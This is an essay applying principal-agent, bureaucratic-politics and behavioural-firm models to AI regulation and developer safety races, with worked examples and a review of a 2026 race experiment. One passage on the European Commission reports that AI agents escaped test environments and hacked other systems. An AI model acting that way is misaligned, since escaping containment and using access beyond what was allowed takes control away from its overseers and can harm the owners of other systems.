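In common agency models, several principals each influence the same agent directly. Authority can also run in a chain, as when a legislature instructs an agency, the agency regulates a firm, and the firm's managers direct its staff. Each party between the legislature and the staff is both an agent and a principal. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain from a client to a wealth manager to an AI system.

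A simulation of eight investment decisions varied what the manager passed on to the system. Leaving out the client's debts and other obligations caused two choices that broke the client's liquidity requirements. Giving the system the wrong weights for the client's and manager's interests changed four choices that would otherwise have been acceptable. In each case the system followed its instructions. An AI safety law could go wrong in the same way between the legislators who pass it and the engineers who apply it, even if nobody disobeys.

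People in a chain may also collude. In 1986 Jean Tirole modelled a principal who relies on a supervisor to report on an agent. The supervisor can hide any evidence they find about the agent, so the agent has a reason to pay for silence. Suppose a developer would save 4 units if a government inspector concealed a failed safety test. The government can prevent this by paying the inspector at least 4 for each failure reported. If the developer has to disguise the bribe, perhaps as a well-paid job later, and the bribe loses half its value in the process, a reward of 2 is enough.

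The government could instead reduce the penalty for failing, which would give the developer less reason to hide a failure but also less reason to make its model safe. A common agency model leaves out this problem if it treats the government and the inspector as two principals who each make the developer an open offer, when in fact the developer is making an offer to the inspector.

To choose between the two models, a modeller can ask who deals with the developer directly. If a legislature acts only through an agency, listing both as principals counts the legislature's wishes twice. If legislators can also cancel the developer's contracts, they are principals too. The modeller must then decide how far to divide each organisation. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, favour starting with individuals, because the mechanisms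 are clearer and easier to check. They accept that treating an agency as a whole can explain its overall performance well, although it hides internal conflicts. They also accept that it is hard to build a model of an agency from individual relationships.

A modeller may not need to treat each of a developer's owners as a separate principal. Bernheim and Whinston treat a company's shareholders as one principal, even when they disagree, because the shareholders set managers' pay by a collective procedure.

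### Offers, penalties and orders in 2026

The government in the release example can only offer money, but real governments can also punish and forbid. Bernheim and Whinston distinguish principals with a constitutional power to impose terms, such as tax authorities, from those that must bargain, and this distinction changes the example a great deal.

| What the government can use | Release | Others pay | Developer ends with | Government ends with |
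|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers only | Fast | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Offers, and a fine of 4 for a fast release | Fast | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Offers, and a loss of 4 for a fast release that benefits nobody | Slow | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| An enforceable order | Slow | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The fine fails because the government in this model values the money as much as the others do. It collects 4 from a fast release, so it offers only 1 for a slow one, and the developer's choice stays the same. A loss that benefits nobody, such as exclusion from a market, makes a fast release less valuable to the group as a whole. A fine would do the same if the regulator cared about safety and not revenue. An order rules out the fast release, whatever the investor offers, so common agency adds nothing to the analysis unless the developer can disobey.

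Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). This early part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits the model well, because a customer that will buy only on its own terms is making something close to an offer. But the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is a penalty rather than an offer.

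The courts disagreed about that penalty. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and its ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The courts decide which penalties the government may use, but they are not further principals, because they offer Anthropic nothing for choosing one policy over another. If the loss of 4 in the table applied only when a court upheld the penalty, the developer would release slowly only if it thought the chance of that was above 50 percent.

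If the California court was right about retaliation, the common agency model fits even less well, because its rewards and penalties depend on what the agent is about to do. Punishing a company for what it has already said can influence only its later choices or those of other companies, so the modeller would need a game with several rounds. The government is also more than one principal here, since the Air Force and the National Security Agency treated Anthropic's products differently.

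In early December, the National Security Agency also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). This request was neither clearly an offer nor clearly an order. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards.

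A request with no reward or penalty attached should have no effect in the model. If it did affect the companies, they may have learned about the danger from it or feared a later order. They may also have wanted these safeguards already, since both companies held back some training of their own that autumn. The model is also harder to apply to two developers, because a pause by one would be worth little to the agency if the other went on to find the same weaknesses. What the agency would offer one company therefore depends on what the other does.

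The European Commission has much clearer powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

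An investigation makes a penalty more likely and lets the Commission see more of what the companies do. The largest percentage fine would equal about 11 days of a company's revenue, so losing access to the European market is probably the more serious threat. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the companies' testing outside the law, and a modeller would also have to estimate the probability that they are right. Hidden action also creates a risk for the Commission, because companies that expect their disclosures to bring penalties have less reason to disclose the next incident.

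Investors seem the most natural example of principals who make offers, but there is little public evidence that they do. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but growth slowed, the company made an operating loss of $567 million, and it had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These figures suggest that Anthropic needs fast growth, but they do not show that any investor offered money for an earlier release.

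The spending commitments should be modelled as a possible influence on the developer's own preferences, not as an offer, because Anthropic must pay them whatever it releases. Suppose such commitments made the developer in the example prefer a fast release by 2, where it used to prefer a slow one by 1. The investor and the cloud partner would then have to pay only 3 for a fast release, half as much as before. To distinguish such commitments from offers, a modeller should check whether a contract's payments depend on release dates.

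## Modelling routines and bargaining inside government

A common agency model treats a government's offer or order as a deliberate choice, but an order can also come from an office's routine or an argument among officials. Any of these could explain the Air Force's order against Anthropic's products, which contractors soon learned they could ignore. The government may have changed its strategy, an office may have sent out a standard instruction that nobody else was ready to enforce, or the officials behind the order may have lost an argument.

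In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) set out three kinds of explanation, which he later called the rational actor, organisational process and governmental politics models.

| Model | What explains a policy | Question about the Soviet missiles in Cuba | Question about the Air Force order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | The state's goals | What did the Soviet Union hope to gain? | What did the United States gain by issuing the order and then not enforcing it? |
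| Organisational process | The standard procedures of large organisations | Which organisations' routines produced each part of the deployment? | Which offices send out such orders, and what triggers them? |
| Governmental politics | Bargaining among officials | Who bargained with whom, and who won? | Which officials wanted the order, and who stopped it? |

Allison compares the analyst to someone watching a chess game on a screen that shows the moves but not who makes them. The moves might come from one player with a plan, as the viewer would first guess, from several organisations that each move their own pieces by a fixed routine, or from several players who bargain over every move.

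Allison calls his two alternatives to the rational actor "conceptual models" and does not claim that anyone has yet turned them into satisfactory theories, so a modeller can't calculate anything from them until someone fills in the missing assumptions.

### Why two of the models overlap

Bendor and Hammond tried to work out what Allison was assuming. They sort models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether several decision-makers share goals, whether decision-makers are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. This gives twelve classes of model, and Allison's organisational process and governmental politics models can fall into the same class.

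| Model | Decision-makers | Rationality | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | One | Perfect | Complete |
| Organisational process, from its central idea | Many, shared goals | Limited | Incomplete |
| Organisational process, from Allison's remarks on rivalry | Many, conflicting goals | Limited | Incomplete |
| Governmental politics, from its central idea | Many, conflicting goals | Perfect | Incomplete |
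| Governmental politics, from Allison's remarks on mistakes | Many, conflicting goals | Limited | Incomplete |

Models of routines and models of bargaining can both explain why a state keeps racing after its rival has paused, but the remedy depends on which explanation is right. Better communication between agencies should fix the problem if they share a goal but pass on news slowly. If they want different things, it may only help the hawks to organise.

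### Simple rules with complicated results

Bendor and Hammond show that organisations following simple routines need not behave predictably. Chess, for example, has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, but more possible games than anyone could ever play. Allison had thought that simple routines made organisations predictable, so that the best forecast for tomorrow was a slight change from today.

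Even a single rule can be enough. Suppose a licensing office decides each year what share of a national stock of computing power AI developers may use. It allows more after a busy year, but cuts back when so much is in use that its inspectors cannot keep up:

next year's share = 3.7 × this year's share × (1 − this year's share).

If the share starts at 40 percent, the next ten are 89, 37, 86, 44, 91, 29, 77, 66, 83 and 53 percent. The rule is deterministic and nobody in the office has changed their mind, but a rival who saw only the shares might well conclude that two factions were fighting over them. Long-range forecasts are also unreliable, because starting at 41 percent instead of 40 would change the last share from 53 to 83 percent.

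Bendor and Hammond do not claim that real agencies follow this rule, and the rule has to react very strongly to produce such swings. With 2.8 in place of 3.7, the share settles at 64 percent. But fixed licensing rules can give unpredictable results for more ordinary reasons. The AI models that companies submit keep changing. Two rules may also apply to the same model without either clearly taking priority, so officials may have to choose between them, as a judge may have to choose between precedents.

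Their next example is an official who learns from experience. Suppose the official funds one of two AI programmes each year. One meets its target with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.5, but the official does not know these figures. A success makes the official more likely to fund the same programme again, and a failure makes it less likely. If the official learns equally fast from both, the better programme gets the money in this share of years:

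(1 − 0.5) / [(1 − 0.7) + (1 − 0.5)] = 62.5 percent.

In the extreme case, an official switches programmes after every failure and never after a success. This official drops the better programme after 30 percent of the years in which it is funded and the worse one after 50 percent, so the better one keeps its funding longer on average but always loses it eventually. Someone who knew each programme's probability of success would always fund the better one and succeed in 70 percent of years, while this official succeeds in 62.5 percent. An outsider might mistake the repeated switching for a struggle between the programmes' supporters, although only one person is deciding.

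Organisations can also do better than their parts. The US Navy had several teams work separately on a key component of its Polaris missile, to raise the odds that one would finish on time. If a state runs three independent AI programmes and each has a 0.3 chance of success, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66.

A rival that judged the state by any one of its programmes would badly underestimate the state. The same arithmetic applies to accidents. If each of three programmes had an independent 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 39 percent.

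Independence is a strong assumption, because programmes in one country often share suppliers and ideas. Suppose all three programmes need a shipment of chips that arrives with probability 0.6. If it arrives, each programme succeeds independently with probability 0.5. Each still has a 0.3 chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 0.66 to 0.53.

### An agency that learns by trial and error

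Bendor and Moe (1985), in *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics*, simulate an agency, a legislature of 101 members and two interest groups. Their agency protects consumers from business, but the same structure would suit an office that enforces safety rules on AI developers. Nobody in the model works out a best choice. The agency and the legislators repeat a change that was followed by an improvement and reverse one that was followed by a loss. Each period runs as follows:

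1. Each legislator takes a position on the agency's budget, between a 10 percent cut and a 10 percent rise. The median position becomes law.
2. In versions with oversight, the legislature harasses the agency with hearings and bad publicity if the last budget rose but enforcement fell.
3. The agency raises or lowers its efficiency, which is the share of its budget that it spends on enforcement.
4. Enforcement, E, equals efficiency times the budget.
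5. Firms and consumers help legislators on their side and oppose the others. The more enforcement costs firms or benefits consumers, the more votes and money each group puts in.
6. Each legislator compares this support with last period's and picks a new position.

With the paper's numbers, firms put in 10 + 0.0046E² and consumers put in 50 + E − 0.002E². The two amounts are equal when E is 184. Legislators gain by raising the budget when it is below that level, because consumers outspend firms there, and by cutting it when it is above.

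Whether the system settles there depends on the agency's goals and how it learns. The last column gives the results when consumers also take into account the taxes that pay for the agency.

| Agency | Enforcement | Efficiency | Enforcement if consumers count taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a bigger budget, starts by raising efficiency | 184 | 74% | 178 |
| Wants a bigger budget, starts by lowering efficiency | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 56 |
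| The same, but adapts slowly | 184 | 51% | 171 |
| Wants a bigger budget and money to spend on itself | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 87 |
| The same, with oversight | 184 | 50% | 170 |
| Wants enforcement of 100 | Swings between 100 and 184 | Almost 0 | 101 |
| Wants enforcement of 300 | 184 | 94% | 174 |

The first two agencies want the same thing and differ only in a random first move. While enforcement is low, the legislature raises the budget whatever the agency does, so each agency concludes that its first move worked and repeats it. Bendor and Moe call this superstitious learning. An agency that adapts slowly escapes this pattern because its budget grows faster than its efficiency falls, so enforcement eventually passes 184. The legislature then starts cutting the budget, and the agency learns that waste is not always rewarded.

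The last two rows suggest that appointing opponents of enforcement affects policy more than appointing supporters does. A legislature can cut the budget of an agency that wants more enforcement than voters and firms will support, but it can't make a reluctant agency spend its money on enforcement. If that holds for AI, a president hostile to regulation could weaken a safety office that Congress funds generously, while a president who appointed enthusiasts for regulation would mainly get a more efficient office.

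The model has no president and no rival state. A modeller could represent the rival through its effect on firms, since developers have more to lose from enforcement when a foreign competitor is racing. If this doubled the political resources that firms commit for each unit of cost, enforcement would settle at 119 instead of 184, although no one's goals had changed. The best level for society in the paper's example is about 150, so enforcement would go from too high to too low.

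Bendor and Moe suspect that well-informed legislators who calculated their best choices would also bring enforcement to 184, with the agency and the groups reacting to them. If so, we cannot tell from the final level of enforcement whether legislators calculate or proceed by trial and error. Only the path to that level would differ, and the path may matter more than the final level if AI develops faster than the system settles.

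### Agencies with no single favourite policy

Both models treat the agency as one decision-maker. Other researchers give it a single favourite policy by averaging the views of its politically appointed head and its permanent staff. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, objects that this averaging has no theoretical basis if the head cannot fully control the staff. In Jo's model, the staff first set a policy, and the head then accepts it or changes it at a fixed cost.

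Suppose the staff want a safety level of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the head wants 80. Each loses one point of payoff for every point between the chosen level and the one they want. Overruling the staff takes time and effort, which lowers the head's payoff by 30 points.

- Between 40 and 60, the staff choose 40. The head would gain only 20 by changing it, so 40 stands.
- Between 60 and 80, the staff choose 60, which stands for the same reason.
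- Between 40 and 80, the head would gain 40 by overruling the staff, so the result is 80.

The agency picks 40 over 60, 60 over 80, and 80 over 40. Both people in it have consistent preferences, but no payoff function could represent the agency's choices. A state that acted this way could not meet Achen's conditions for treating it as a single actor.

The agency is still predictable. If the staff may propose any policy, they propose 50, the lowest that the head will leave alone. The table shows the outcomes under other heads.

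| Policy the head wants | Resulting policy | Average of head and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 70 | 40 | 55 |
| 80 | 50 | 60 |
| 90 | 60 | 65 |

A legislature that wants 50 should therefore choose a head who wants 80. This contradicts the "ally principle", the standard result that politicians should delegate to whoever is closest to their own views. Jo and Rothenberg (2014), in *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, also conclude that hierarchy is enough to undermine the principle. A president who appoints a fierce safety advocate is therefore not necessarily one too, and may be compensating for staff who care less about safety than the president does.

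These results depend on how the head supervises the staff. If corrections take increasingly more effort as they get larger, the staff can exaggerate their first draft so that the head's correction produces exactly the policy they wanted, and the head's views make no difference. If the head notices only half of all drafts, staff who want 10 will propose 10. The policy is then 10 half the time and 80 when the head notices. When every available head and staff are that far apart, the legislature does better with people close to its own position.

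The running example has only two policies, so it cannot produce Jo's cycle. Suppose the president has C = 1.5 but the staff choose first between racing and pausing.

| President's cost of overruling the staff | Staff with C = 0.5 | Staff with C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Pause if the rival pauses, otherwise race | Pause if the rival pauses, otherwise race |
| 0.05 | Pause if the rival pauses, otherwise race | Always pause |
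| 0.10 | Always race | Always pause |

Each of these states acts like a single player with some value of C, so the modeller can keep the baseline. But in the bottom row, the modeller has to get that value from the staff, not from the president's speeches.

An agency's staff may also change. In *Quitting in Protest*, Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020) model officials who care about policy and lose motivation when a president imposes decisions from the centre. Some quit. Moderates are the most likely to leave, because officials with more extreme views may wait for the next president. After several changes of government, an agency could contain mostly extremists and people who do little work. Officials who stay may resist in other ways. Heo and Wirsching examine when officials can use their control over public services to damage politicians whose reforms they oppose.

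### What a bargaining model must specify

Allison never properly explains why the president in his governmental politics model would bargain with people he can dismiss. Bendor and Hammond find two reasons in the literature. Subordinates may have allies outside the executive, especially in Congress, or they may know more than the president does. But Bendor and Hammond doubt that better information leads to bargaining. If subordinates started to bargain over a problem the president was unaware of, he would notice that something was wrong, so they would do better to influence him quietly.

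Bendor and Hammond also doubt that the missile crisis fits the model. Allison's own evidence suggests that President Kennedy made the decision and got the blockade he preferred, whereas the model describes policies as unintended results of bargaining. In a study that Bendor and Hammond cite, officials' infighting shaped policy mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention or had no clear view.

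A formal version would first have to separate goals from beliefs. Two officials with the same goals may disagree about whether racing is dangerous, but each has a reason to try persuading the other before offering a deal. New safety tests could settle that disagreement, but not a dispute over goals between officials who agree on the risk, where one puts C at 0.5 and the other at 3.

It would also have to say who moves, in what order, and what each person knows. Suppose a president and two bureau chiefs rank four policies:

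| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Race with licences | Treaty | Unrestricted race | Pause |
| Defence chief | Unrestricted race | Race with licences | Treaty | Pause |
| Diplomatic chief | Treaty | Race with licences | Pause | Unrestricted race |

Each chief compares two policies and sends the one he prefers to the president, who chooses between the two he receives. If the defence chief handles the unrestricted race and the race with licences, he sends the unrestricted race. The diplomatic chief sends the treaty, and the president chooses the treaty. If a reorganisation gives the treaty to the defence chief and the race with licences to the diplomatic chief, the president receives the unrestricted race and the race with licences. He chooses the race with licences, so the reorganisation has changed the policy even though the same people hold the same preferences.

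This happens because the defence chief sends his own favourite without thinking about what the president will do next. If he knew the president's ranking, he would send the race with licences under the first arrangement too, since he prefers it to a treaty. The reorganisation would then change nothing. Allison mentions positions, channels and rules of the game, but not in enough detail to tell which of these results to expect.

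### When to keep the informal account

Bendor's *Formal Models of Bureaucracy* (1988) warns that translating silly ideas into mathematics does little good, although formalizing a promising idea can reveal what it implies and whether it contradicts itself. Allison's questions led him to information about the missile crisis that, according to one reviewer, nobody had thought to look for. In the revised edition of *Essence of Decision*, the book that grew out of his paper, he and Philip Zelikow still argue that using several lenses improves an analyst's understanding of a crisis.

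An informal account can also include things that are very hard to fit into a small model, such as a misunderstood message, an exhausted official or an old grudge. In a decision that a few people make once, any of these might matter more than the formal rules. Bendor and Hammond acknowledge that turning Allison's book into proper models would have taken much work and might have lost him many readers.

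As with invented arenas, the danger is that an account with room for everything can fit any outcome. Allison's list of influences on policy includes officials' personalities, their debts to outside groups and even their metabolisms. Bendor and Hammond argue that the governmental politics model has too many variables to explain even the missile crisis well, and they recommend starting with a few, such as authority, expertise and outside support. Bernstein's review of the 1999 edition, *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, finds that some of the original conceptual problems remain unsolved.

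The informal account is therefore most useful before the modeller chooses a game. Interviews and documents might show who drafted the Air Force order, who had to approve it, who could suspend it and what each of them knew at the time. A modeller could use those facts to write down a game with three or four players. The public record alone fits all three of Allison's models equally well.

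## Modelling developers that react to missed targets

Allison took much of his organisational process model from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) by Richard Cyert and James March. Unlike his version, theirs includes rules a modeller can calculate with.

Cyert and March treat a company as a coalition of groups with different goals. In an AI developer, investors may want revenue, sales staff may want more customers, and the safety team may want longer tests. The groups never fully settle these differences. For each goal, the company sets a target that every group can accept, called an aspiration level, which is the lowest result it regards as good enough. It attends to one goal at a time, usually one whose target it is missing. When a result falls below the target, the company searches for a remedy, starting near the problem and with options close to what it already does. A company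 that beats its targets builds up slack, meaning spare money, staff or time that can carry it through a bad year.

A developer of this kind shortens its tests after missing a sales target and lengthens them again after an accident. It never weighs a catastrophe against a win, as the baseline's player does whenever it chooses, so its model has no C.

### How targets move

Cyert and March's rule for updating a target is

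new aspiration = a₁ × old aspiration + a₂ × own latest result + a₃ × rivals' latest result,

where the weights add up to 1. Luo and Shinkle (2024) interpret each weight as the attention a company gives to that comparison. If a₃ is zero, the company judges itself only by its own record. A field study of a financial company, *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, confirmed that old targets and recent results both affect new targets.

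Suppose developers A and B share a market, and each releases one model per round and has a target for its market share. A developer that met its latest target tests its next model for 12 weeks. One that missed it tests for 4 weeks, releases early and takes 6 percentage points of the market from a rival that tested for 12. If both test for the same time, their shares stay the same. A starts with 65 percent of the market and B with 35 percent, and both have a target of 50 percent. Each developer's new target is half its old target plus half its latest share.

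| Round | A's share | A's target | B's share | B's target | Who cuts testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 50 | B |
| 2 | 59 | 57.5 | 41 | 42.5 | B |
| 3 | 53 | 58.3 | 47 | 41.8 | A |
| 4 | 59 | 55.6 | 41 | 44.4 | B |
| 5 | 53 | 57.3 | 47 | 42.7 | A |
| 6 | 59 | 55.2 | 41 | 44.8 | B |

From round 3, the two developers take turns cutting their testing. A cuts its testing while still ahead because it is used to 59 percent and got only 53. Changing the weights would not stop this, since any average of 53 and 59 lies between them, so A would still miss its target at 53 and beat it at 59.

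If a release has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident after full testing and a 5 percent chance after short testing, the chance of at least one accident in six rounds is 31 percent, compared with 11 percent if both developers always tested fully. An inspector who visited A in rounds 3 and 4 would think it reckless the first time and careful the second, although A followed the same rule throughout.

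In a second version, each developer's target also depends on its rival's share, with weights of 0.5 on the previous target and 0.25 on each developer's share. The two shares always add up to 100, so both targets stay at 50. B then cuts its testing for three rounds and overtakes A by 53 to 47, after which the two take turns cutting. The two versions differ most for a developer that has been behind for years. If B has long held 35 percent, a target based only on its own record is 35 and B tests fully, but a target that also depends on A's share stays at 50 and B keeps cutting.

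The version with rivals also oddly implies that a leader may aim for less than it already has, as A does when it aims for 50 percent while holding 65. Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations*, make this objection to models that blend a company's record with its industry's average. They compared such blends with two alternatives, using data on research spending, uncertainty about earnings and financial misreporting. The first alternative gives each company two separate targets, one from its own past and one from its industry. In the second, companies below the industry average aim for the average, and those above it aim to beat their own last result by 5 percent. Both alternatives explained the data much better than the blend, and the first did slightly better than the second.

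In the example, A aims for 68 percent and B for 50 under the switching rule, so both miss their targets and cut their testing. Neither gains any customers, so both keep cutting, and the chance of an accident in six rounds rises to 46 percent. A modeller who finds that two developers take turns being reckless should therefore check whether they still do so under a different rule for setting targets.

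Slack can end the cycle. If developers based their targets on their own records and used spare money to absorb any shortfall of 5 points or less, B would cut its testing in the first round and neither developer would cut testing after that. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* used Cyert and March's two-firm model to examine how far two firms diverge when they differ in only one routine. A modeller could do the same for developers that differ only in their testing rules.

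### A laggard that calculates its chances

A rational developer that is far behind may do the opposite of B. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that can each give up safety to perform better in a race. Each state gets 0 from a disaster, 1 from a safe win and 1 − η from a safe loss, where η is the enmity between the states and works like W in the baseline. The paper also measures how decisive a small lead is, and this measure equals 1/σ.

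Suppose both states know the capability gap, Δ, and even a tiny lead in performance guarantees victory. Until the leader reaches full safety at Δ = η, the equilibrium is

leader's safety = Δ/η, laggard's safety = (1 − η) × Δ/η.

With η at 0.5, this gives:

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0.50 |

The leader uses its whole advantage to increase safety and still narrowly wins. In the middle row, losing to a leader with a safety level of 0.5 is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the laggard, so it has no reason to win with a safety level below 0.25. As the gap grows, the leader becomes safer, losing becomes less bad, and the laggard gives up less safety to compete. But when η is 1, losing is worth nothing to the laggard, so it abandons safety no matter how far behind it is.

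This case reproduces the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowing the rival's capability made the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this effect depends on how decisive a lead is. In their main simulation, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when 1/σ is above about 6. In the running example, σ is 0.2 and 1/σ is 5, so public knowledge would be safer. If σ were 0.1, 1/σ would be 10 and public knowledge would be more dangerous.

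If each state knows only its own capability, weak states take the most risk, because they cannot tell whether the rival is too far ahead to catch. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build intercontinental missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. They contrast this with countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons but knew they were too far behind for racing to be worthwhile. These cases fit the model, but the contests were of different kinds, and the countries had many other reasons for what they did.

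In both models, laggards can be less careful than leaders, so observing this does not favour either. The models differ on what happens when everyone learns that the gap has widened. A rational laggard becomes more careful unless enmity is total, while a developer that compares itself with its rival keeps cutting its tests until it catches up.

### What companies below their targets do

Most of the evidence on missed targets comes from ordinary companies. Greve (2003), in *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, studied shipbuilders and found that high performance reduced both research spending and launches of innovations, as the theory predicts. Slack, or spare money, increased research spending, so its effect is not only to reduce the pressure to innovate. *Cost reduction vs innovative search in R&D* found, by contrast, that companies spent more on research the better they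 did relative to their rivals, which suggests that those behind looked for costs to cut.

March and the psychologist Zur Shapira argued that such conflicts arise because managers watch two reference points, a target (the aspiration level) and a survival point below which the company fails. In their account, managers who focus on the target take risks to reach it, while those who focus on survival avoid risks that could make the company fail. *Aspirations or survival* reports four randomised studies of this idea. In the first, people who focused on the target chose the risky option more often when they were below it.

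Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, add that managers focus on whichever is closer, their target or the point at which the company would fail, and that a large company can fall further before it fails. Suppose two developers both aim for 50 percent of a market and both have 40. A start-up that would fail at 35 is closer to failure than to its target, so it plays safe. A giant that could survive at 5 is closer to its target, so it takes risks. The start-up would start taking risks above 42.5, halfway between its two points, and the giant would start playing safe below 27.5.

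Audia and Greve tested this on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, treating factory expansion as the risky choice. By their estimates, a return on equity 10 percentage points below a company's usual level was associated with about 7 percent less machinery at the smallest firm and about 31 percent more at the largest. When they used return on assets and a broader measure of expansion instead, large firms showed no clear response. A firm's performance relative to other shipbuilders had no significant effect on its machinery, which is a problem for a race model in which developers watch their rivals.

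Reviews of the wider literature suggest that any general effect is small. Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, combined 263 estimates from 156 studies and found average effects between −0.106 and 0.055, depending on the type of target, response and company. An earlier version of their analysis, *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, found stronger evidence that companies look for solutions than that they change what they do. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), which covers 113 studies, also found that the response depends heavily on circumstances. A modeller should therefore not assume that every developer cuts its testing when it misses a target.

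Financial caution is also different from safety. A shipbuilder that avoids risk does not build a new factory, but an AI start-up close to bankruptcy might save money by dismissing its testers. March and Shapira's reversal would then lead the start-up to take fewer financial risks but test its models less carefully.

### The July 2026 race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the question directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned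 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Losers faced no such risk. These are a player's expected earnings if both players stick to one choice throughout:

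| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

If players have only these two strategies, the games with a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent are stag hunts. But players could also mix safe and unsafe rounds, and one unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, playing one unsafe round carries a 10 percent risk and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

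Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main regressions use 2,888 choices by 338 people. The results supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent had no effect (−0.03 standard deviations), with participants choosing the unsafe option 56 percent of the time in both treatments. People's general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. When the maximum was 10 percent, participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more, but the researchers added that treatment after seeing how people behaved in the others.

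The claim in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of how choices changed from round to round. The clearest result is that, in the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had chosen unsafe. That fits the baseline's conditional pauser, which matches its rival, at least as well as it fits a company reacting to a missed target.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. In the simpler regressions, players who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose the unsafe option. The fullest regression lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round, and its coefficients imply the following.

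| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing unsafe for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

The regression directly tests only the first of these. The result is just significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that falling behind encourages unsafe choices, but their estimates support this only when the player chose safely in the previous round.

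In this game, each unsafe choice adds half a step to a player's position, so the player behind is always the one who has chosen unsafe less often. The regressions therefore cannot show whether being behind changes how people act or whether people who already act differently end up behind.

In a separate regression of the preregistered type, players were less likely to choose unsafe if they had just done so and their rival had not. This resembles the alternation between A and B, but the main regressions showed no clear effect of a player's own last move.

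The experiment does not settle the disagreement with Emery-Xu and colleagues either, because a setback harms only the player who suffers it, and a laggard who stays behind cannot suffer one. In their model a disaster harms both sides, which can make a laggard prefer a safe defeat. A better test would give one player a head start of random size, tell both players about it, and make a setback cost both of them their earnings. The rational model would then predict fewer unsafe choices by laggards who started further behind, whether the players were people or language models. But a person playing a company has no investors or safety team to satisfy, so even this test would leave out Cyert and March's coalition.

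### Data on real developers

For real developers, the models make different predictions about what happens after a widely known loss of ground.

| Model | What the laggard does | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rational race | Becomes more careful as the gap grows | Enmity and how decisive a lead is |
| Target based on rivals | Keeps cutting its testing until it catches up | Which rivals it watches |
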